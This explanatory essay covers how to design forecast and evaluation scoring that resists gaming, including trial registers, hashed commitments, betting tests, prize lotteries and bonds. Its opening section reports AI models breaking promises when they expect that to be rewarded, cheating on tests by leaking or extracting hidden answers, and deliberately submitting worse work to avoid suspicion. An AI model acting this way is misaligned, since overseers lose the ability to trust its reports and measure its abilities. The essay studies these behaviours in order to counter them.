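Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow what they believe a grader rewards when their developer wants something else. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each, one on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

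In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

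The late version was much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend in tests of coding style, which didn't involve honesty. None of these versions was the released o3, so the percentages don't show how often that model breaks promises. The experiment also didn't measure stated confidence or write-ups. But it does show that a model's honesty can depend on its beliefs about the grader, and that this dependence can grow during training.

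The effect on self-reports depends on whether the grader can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving a correct answer, and the grader is another language model that accepts half of all wrong answers because they sound plausible. The grader will then mark the answer correct with probability

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

Under the three-point penalty, answering now earns an average of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points instead of $-0.6$, so bluffing raises the model's score. A Brier reward would teach the model to state 80% confidence, which matches the share of its answers that the grader marks correct but is 20 percentage points above the share that are actually correct.

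A model that only maximizes its score gains nothing by misreporting to a grader it can't fool. Damani and colleagues checked the HotpotQA answers against a fixed answer key, so a persuasive wrong answer got no credit. The late version of o3 also broke its promise least often, 9% of the time, when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

Passing an automatic test can't confirm a model's claim to have solved a task if the model was able to see or change the test. METR (2026) tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol did on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measurement of Sol's ability depended heavily on how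 METR treated these attempts.

A model may also make its results look worse to avoid suspicion, so even a modest claim may be dishonest. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Even a perfect grader can't guarantee that a model will report accurately once it is in use. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues warn that a model trained to satisfy a grader may behave differently where nobody is grading. Someone who asks a chatbot how sure it is usually has no answer key, and the model may be able to detect that. Good calibration in tests is then reassuring only if training made the model report accurately even when it expects no score.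 A model that reports accurately only when it expects a score would do equally well in those tests.

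## Which scoring designs are harder to game?

A track record is hardest to game when forecasters have to register every forecast in advance, answer questions that someone else chose, and let someone else judge the results. They can still game it by opening several accounts, making risky forecasts in the hope of coming first, or announcing their results when their score happens to be high, so scorers also need other designs.

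### Registering forecasts and trials in advance

A public register lists forecasts or trials before anyone knows the results. It counters selective disclosure, because readers can see failures and missing results as well as successes.

Medicine has the most experience with registers. A clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the data can pick whichever looks best. If they test a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 22\%$. A 1997 US law created the register ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers have to name their primary outcome in advance.

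In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

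Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success. That is close to the earlier rate, which suggests that choosing outcomes afterwards explains much of the drop.

Kaplan and Irvin caution that their study can't show that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Because registration and the year 2000 divide the trials in exactly the same way, the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around that time.

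Evidence from other fields is less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* found that registered psychology studies had larger samples than unregistered ones but no fewer positive results. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. One possible reason is that researchers registered the trials they expected to succeed. Registration therefore probably does not usually produce a fall as large as the one from 57% to 8%.

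Registration also does little good if nobody compares the published report with the register. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. The journals had endorsed guidelines that require a report to give every outcome chosen in advance and declare any changes. Reports of 58 trials broke those guidelines. Across all 67, only 76% of primary outcomes were reported correctly, and the average report added 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them. Authors could have avoided most of these errors with a sentence of explanation, because the study counted declared changes as correct.

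Outsiders used the register to find errors in the reports of 58 trials, and they sent the journals a correction letter for each trial. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published none. The register gave the outsiders no power to get the errors corrected.

Forecasts should be easier to check than medical outcomes, since a computer can compare a registered probability with a published one. But people can still choose not to register their forecasts. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* reports that researchers registered only about 59% of a large sample of trials in advance.

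### Sealed forecasts

Some forecasts have to stay private for a while. For example, a safety evaluator may not want to publish a working attack. A hashed commitment lets the evaluator prove later what they predicted without revealing it now.

A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and finding a second file with the same string should be impractical. The forecaster publishes the string before the outcome is known and the file afterward, and anyone can check that they match. The file needs to include a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could hash "The probability is 1%", "The probability is 2%" and so on until one matched.

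Sealing a forecast prevents people from changing it, but not from making many forecasts and revealing only the right one. A forecaster could publish 1,024 strings, one for each combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and later open only the one that was entirely right. To prevent this, a register has to list all of a forecaster's strings under one name and give the worst possible score to any they never open. It also has to record the dates itself, since a forecaster who controls the dates could seal a forecast after the event and backdate it.

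### Filling the gaps

Forecasters who register every forecast can still choose easy questions. A fixed question set prevents this if skipped questions get a default score.

Suppose a well-informed forecaster is 95% sure of the answer to each of the three easy questions in a set and 70% sure of the answer to each of the seven hard ones. The forecaster's expected Brier score is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ on each easy question and $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ on each hard one.

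| What the forecaster does | How the site treats gaps | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all ten honestly | No gaps | 0.161 |
| Answers only the three easy ones | Ignores them | 0.048 |
| Answers only the three easy ones | Scores them as 50% | 0.189 |

The forecaster who skips seven questions looks more than three times as good as the one who answers everything if skipped questions are ignored, but looks worse if they are scored as 50% forecasts. Under the 50% default, a well-calibrated forecaster can't expect to gain by skipping, because an honest forecast of probability $q$ has an expected score of $q(1-q)$, which is never worse than the 0.25 given to a skipped question. But an overconfident forecaster can gain by skipping. Someone who says 95% about events that happen 70% of the time has an expected score of 0.2725, which is worse than 0.25.

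Treating a skipped question as a 50% forecast is harsh when most of the questions are about unlikely events. Someone who knows only that such events are rare can say 5% every time and score far better than an expert who skipped them. A site can instead fill gaps with the crowd's forecast, so that skipping neither helps nor hurts a forecaster who is compared with the crowd. But then a forecaster who answers almost nothing looks as good as the crowd, so the site also needs to publish each person's coverage, which is the share of questions they answered and the share of the time the questions were open that their forecasts covered.

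When the question set is fixed, whoever writes it chooses the questions, not the forecaster. A company that writes its own set can choose questions that suit its model, so the set should come from someone with no stake in the results.

### Averaging over time and keeping every version

A default score can also cover the days before someone's first forecast. Sam, who waited until day 91 of a 100-day question and then said 95%, would get

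$$0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.0025 = 0.225,$$

which is exactly what Ruth got for saying 50% from the start and 95% at the end. Waiting no longer makes him look better than she does.

A score averaged over time has to cover the question's full scheduled length, even if the question ends early. Otherwise it can reward exaggerated forecasts, as Sempere and Lawsen proved for Good Judgment Open's rule.

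A permanent log stops people from overwriting old forecasts. Each new entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry would break every later link. Someone outside the organisation has to hold copies, or the owner could rebuild the whole chain. Such a log would have revealed the changes to stock analysts' past ratings without anyone having to find old downloads. The log should cover question wording and resolution rules as well as probabilities, because changing what a question means can improve a score as much as changing the forecast.

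Time-averaged scores also reward frequent updates. A bot that updates every hour may beat a person with better judgement who updates once a month. That makes sense if users want the most current probability, but it makes the score a less direct measure of judgement.

### Letting someone else decide the outcome

Forecasters who resolve their own questions can interpret them in their own favor. Ray Kurzweil's grades for his own predictions differed widely from those given by outside volunteers, which shows how much this can matter. Under independent resolution, someone with no stake in the result decides, using criteria and sources published beforehand. It also helps if the resolver doesn't know who made which forecast.

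COMPare shows that outsiders can do this kind of work carefully. One researcher compared each trial with its original plan, a second checked the comparison, and a senior researcher repeated it. The team then published its working for every trial so that the trials' authors and editors could object. Goldacre and colleagues learned of only two mistakes they had made among 756 discrepancies. Other mistakes may have gone unnoticed, but the people the team criticised had good reason to look for them.

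The work took one to seven hours per trial. Independent resolvers can't fix a badly worded question, so a forecaster who expects them to read the rules literally can still profit from a loophole. Resolvers may also favour whoever pays them.

### Testing by betting

Once a resolver has settled the outcomes, readers still have to judge whether a good record could be luck. Ordinary significance tests assume a number of forecasts fixed in advance. A forecaster who checks the results after every question and announces them as soon as they look good will pass the test by luck too often.

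Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, describes an alternative. The forecaster starts with a stake of 1, which can be imaginary money, and bets against a baseline such as the crowd's forecast. After each question, the stake changes by the ratio of the two probabilities for what actually happened:

$$\text{new stake} = \text{old stake} \times \frac{\text{forecaster's probability}}{\text{baseline's probability}}.$$

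Let the forecaster's probability for the event be $p$ and the baseline's be $b$. If the baseline is right, the event happens with probability $b$, and the average multiplier is

$$b \times \frac{p}{b} + (1-b) \times \frac{1-p}{1-b} = p + (1-p) = 1.$$

So nobody can expect to gain by betting against a correct baseline, and the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. Even if forecasters stop on reaching 20, their average final stake is at most 1, and it would be higher than that if more than one in 20 of them finished with 20. The general result is called Ville's inequality. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) points out that the betting strategy has to be fixed in advance, although it can include rules for responding to earlier results.

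For example, suppose the baseline probability is 50% for each answer on every question, and the forecaster gives one of the two answers 70%. The stake is multiplied by $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$ if that answer is right and by $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ if it is wrong.

| Questions | Right | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | $1.4^7 \times 0.6^3 \approx 2.3$ |
| 20 | 14 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 28 | 26.9 |

Seven right out of ten is weak evidence, but 28 out of 40 is fairly strong. A forecaster who got the first nine questions right would have a stake of about 20.7 and could stop there. The result would still be valid, because the limit of 1 in 20 holds whenever the forecaster stops. Someone with a promising stake of 5 could also continue with new questions, which an ordinary test wouldn't allow. Shafer suggests that multiplying the stake by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

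The baseline is the weak point of this design. If it gives 50% to events that everyone knows are unlikely, a forecaster who gives them 5% multiplies the stake by 1.9 each time one fails to happen, and has almost 25 times the original stake after five such events fail to happen. The baseline also has to be taken at the same time as the forecast. Otherwise Sam could bet on day 91 against what the crowd thought on day 1.

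Long-range forecasts cause another difficulty because they overlap. Someone who predicts inflation a year ahead every month has made 11 more forecasts before learning how the first turned out. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, explain that multiplying the results is then invalid. One solution divides the forecasts into 12 series that don't overlap, takes the highest stake each series has reached, and averages them. The average must reach about 135 instead of 20 to keep the same 1 in 20 guarantee. Quarterly forecasts of when AGI will arrive overlap too, so they would also need a higher threshold.

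Grob and colleagues used such tests to bet against the calibration of models that forecast US, euro area and Swiss inflation. Some models were badly overconfident during the global financial crisis or the post-pandemic inflation. Tests on the whole period often missed these failures, partly because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The same idea can help evaluators of AI. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses bets to rule out possible values for a model's accuracy as its answers come in.

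### Counting every account and attempt

Suppose a forecaster opens two accounts and, on a question with even odds, forecasts 100% from one and 0% from the other. One account gets a perfect score of 0 and the other gets 1. If the forecaster shows only the successful account, readers see a perfect forecast. The two accounts average 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 that a single forecast of 50% would have scored.

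A site can prevent people from being judged by their best account alone by verifying identities and averaging all of each person's accounts. Otherwise, readers need to discount the best result for the number of attempts, as the deflated Sharpe ratio does for trading strategies. The betting test has a simple version of this discount. In Shafer's example, a scientist tests 20 factors and bets $1 on each. The first 19 bets lose and the last pays $20. The last bet alone multiplied her money by 20, but she bet $20 in total, so her score is 1.

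Dividing by 20 can be too severe if the earlier tests were promising. If the scientist had carried her stake from one test to the next, several modest gains could have multiplied into a large one. But she would have had to choose that method before seeing the results.

Neither discount works if people can hide their attempts, so both depend on a register. Sempere and Lawsen describe how a forecaster can also make bad forecasts from many puppet accounts, which lowers the crowd's accuracy and improves the forecaster's own score relative to it. Using the crowd's median instead of its average makes this harder, but enough puppets could still move the median.

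### Prizes by lottery

A contest that gives its prize to the forecaster with the best score encourages people to gamble by making extreme predictions. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event that has a 50% chance of happening. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is right but can't win, because Bob has the best score if the event happens and Charlie has it if it doesn't.

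The lottery that Witkowski and colleagues proposed gives every entrant a ticket whose value depends on their score. Let $R_i$ be one minus entrant $i$'s Brier score, so that higher is better. With $n$ entrants, $i$ wins with probability

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \text{average } R \text{ of the other entrants}\right).$$

These probabilities always add up to 1. Entrants can't influence the others' scores, so they can improve their own chance only by improving their own expected Brier score, which means reporting what they believe.

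| Entrant | Chance if the best score wins | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, honest (50%) | 0% | 38.7% |
| Bob (90%) | 50% | 30.7% |
| Charlie (10%) | 50% | 30.7% |

If Alice said 100% instead, her chance of winning would rise from zero to 50% in the ordinary contest but fall from 38.7% to 30.3% in the lottery.

The formula that keeps entrants honest also means that the best forecaster often loses. It never gives anyone more than a $2/n$ chance of winning, so the best of 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster almost always wins. But this version guarantees honesty only if entrants treat the questions as unrelated, so the guarantee fails when one election would settle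 many of them.

The lottery can also require an impractical number of questions. Suppose an organiser wants to be 95% sure of picking someone whose accuracy is within 0.1 Brier points of the best of 100 entrants. The formulas in Frongillo and colleagues guarantee this after about 444,000 questions with the lottery, or about 1,500 if everyone is honest and the best score wins. Smaller numbers might be enough in practice, but few contests have even 1,500 questions. Frongillo and colleagues show that another method needs roughly as many questions as an honest contest. It picks the winner at random, with odds that improve smoothly as an entrant's total score improves. Only slight misreporting can then benefit an entrant.

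Adding more questions to a contest may be a simpler remedy. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two forecasts. Distorting a single forecast helped much less once there were about ten questions.

Lotteries also make extra accounts more valuable, since each one is another chance to win. If Bob entered twice with the same forecast of 90%, his total chance of winning would rise from 31% to 47%. An organiser who uses a lottery therefore has to check identities.

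### Wagers and bonds

A wager transfers money from the person who was wrong to the one who was right. A bond is a deposit, and a forecaster loses all or part of it if the forecast scores badly. Both make forecasters risk money on predictions that would otherwise be free, and both make extra accounts expensive.

Suppose a forecaster puts up $10,000 and, after the outcome, receives or pays

$$\$10{,}000 \times (0.25 - \text{Brier score}).$$

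A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects to gain $400 by reporting 70% and to lose $500 by reporting 100%. Someone who makes opposite predictions from two accounts gains $2,500 on one and loses $7,500 on the other, so they are certain to lose $5,000 overall.

This formula overpays for easy questions. Anyone who says 95% about something that is obviously 95% likely expects to gain $2,025. Replacing 0.25 with the baseline's Brier score fixes this, because people who copy the baseline then get nothing. But someone who knows no more than the baseline then has no reason to post a bond, so requiring bonds will probably reduce the number of forecasts.

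A stake also has to be large compared with what the forecaster gains from being believed. A $10,000 bond means little to a company that expects a bold prediction to attract investors. A forecaster can also cancel the risk by betting the other way elsewhere. The evidence that money improves accuracy is mixed, since play-money traders predicted football as accurately as real-money traders. The best argument for a bond is that it makes empty claims and extra accounts expensive.

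Prizes and profits also discourage people from explaining their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading Metaculus forecaster who wrote fewer comments after realising that "it's better for me not to share". Organisers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress eventually required at least three comments from each participant. The forum post *the near term potential of ai forecasting for public* argues that a good record and faith in markets may not persuade society on high-stakes questions if nobody explains the reasoning.

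### Scoring people who never signed up

All these designs need willing participants, and a chief executive is unlikely to post a bond on predictions made in an interview. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes using AI to track the reliability of public figures without their cooperation. Software would collect a person's past statements, date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. An AI model would check the predictions against what happened and combine the results into a rating for each kind of statement. Readers would see the rating in their browser, with a warning for unreliable speakers, and could inspect or adjust the method.

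Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if many readers share the result. It considers the social problems harder than the technical ones. Speakers with poor ratings would attack the tool or build rival tools, and some might sue. People might also protect their ratings by saying only boring things or deleting old statements, so Forethought suggests tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes them.

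For vague claims, it suggests averaging over the plausible interpretations. If the tool gives 60% weight to a reading under which a prediction came true and 40% to one under which it failed, the speaker gets 0.6 of a success. That is fair for one ambiguous remark, but someone who is always vague would get partial credit every time. An AI that already knows the outcome might also let that knowledge affect how it interprets the claim. The tool would be harder to game if it fixed the interpretations and their weights when the person spoke.

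Another forum post, *tracking expert influential predictions about ai*, warns that someone could build a good record and then use the trust it earned to promote one bad prediction at a crucial moment. No scoring rule prevents this, because the damage comes before the outcome is known. The post advises against concentrating trust in a very small number of highly rated people.

### A proposed protocol for forecasters, evaluators and models

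The protocol that follows is a proposal assembled from these designs, and nobody has tested the combination.

For people who forecast AI progress, an outside body would publish perhaps 40 questions a year, each with a resolver, sources and a baseline forecast. Forecasters would enter under a verified name and post a small bond. The body would log every forecast permanently, average scores over each question's full scheduled length and count any gap as a forecast of 50%. It would also run a betting test against the baseline. Forecasters could copy the baseline on questions they knew nothing about to avoid the penalty for a gap, but they would earn no credit for skill by doing so. The body would award any prize by lottery, or by the smoother method if there were enough questions.

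Safety evaluators would register the model version, the number and kinds of attempts, the rule for stopping, and a claim that could prove false, such as that fewer than 20 in every 100,000 answers will contain a certain kind of harmful content in the three months after release. They would publish hashes of any dangerous details and let an auditor see the details themselves. The log would include every batch of tests, even those run before a fix. After release, someone independent of the developer would measure the real rate and compare the forecast with one that assumed no change from the previous model. Part of the evaluators' fee would depend on the forecast's accuracy, and none of it on whether the model passed.

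A design for AI models that is harder to game would have the software running the model record every attempt, so that nobody had to rely on the model's own account. The model would state its chance of success before each task in a fixed set, and again after finishing. Graders who were not involved in its training would redo or closely inspect a random sample of the work. If a model overstated its results on one task in ten, a sample of 50 tasks would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one overstatement, though the graders would still have to recognise it. Developers who used these scores in training would need new tasks and different graders for the scores they published. If they tested the model on past events, they would also need to adjust for leakage.

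The protocol would take a lot of work. If resolving a question took as long as checking a trial did in COMPare, 40 questions would take between 40 and 280 hours a year, not counting the time needed to write them and verify forecasters. Bonds, public failures and penalties for gaps would also lead some people to stop forecasting in public. Losing those with little to say wouldn't matter much, but some experts would leave too, particularly if their employers worried about how a poor score would look.

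The protocol could also discourage warnings about rare events. Suppose ten unrelated dangers each have a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster correctly says 5%, and the baseline says 1%. There is a 60% chance that none of them happens, which would cut the forecaster's stake to 0.66 and make the less accurate baseline look better. If exactly one happens, the stake rises to about 3.4. A forecaster who cares about their reputation over the next year may therefore prefer to say 1% rather than warn about the dangers. Scorers can reduce this pressure by waiting for more questions before publishing a ranking, but evaluators of catastrophic risks may never have enough questions.
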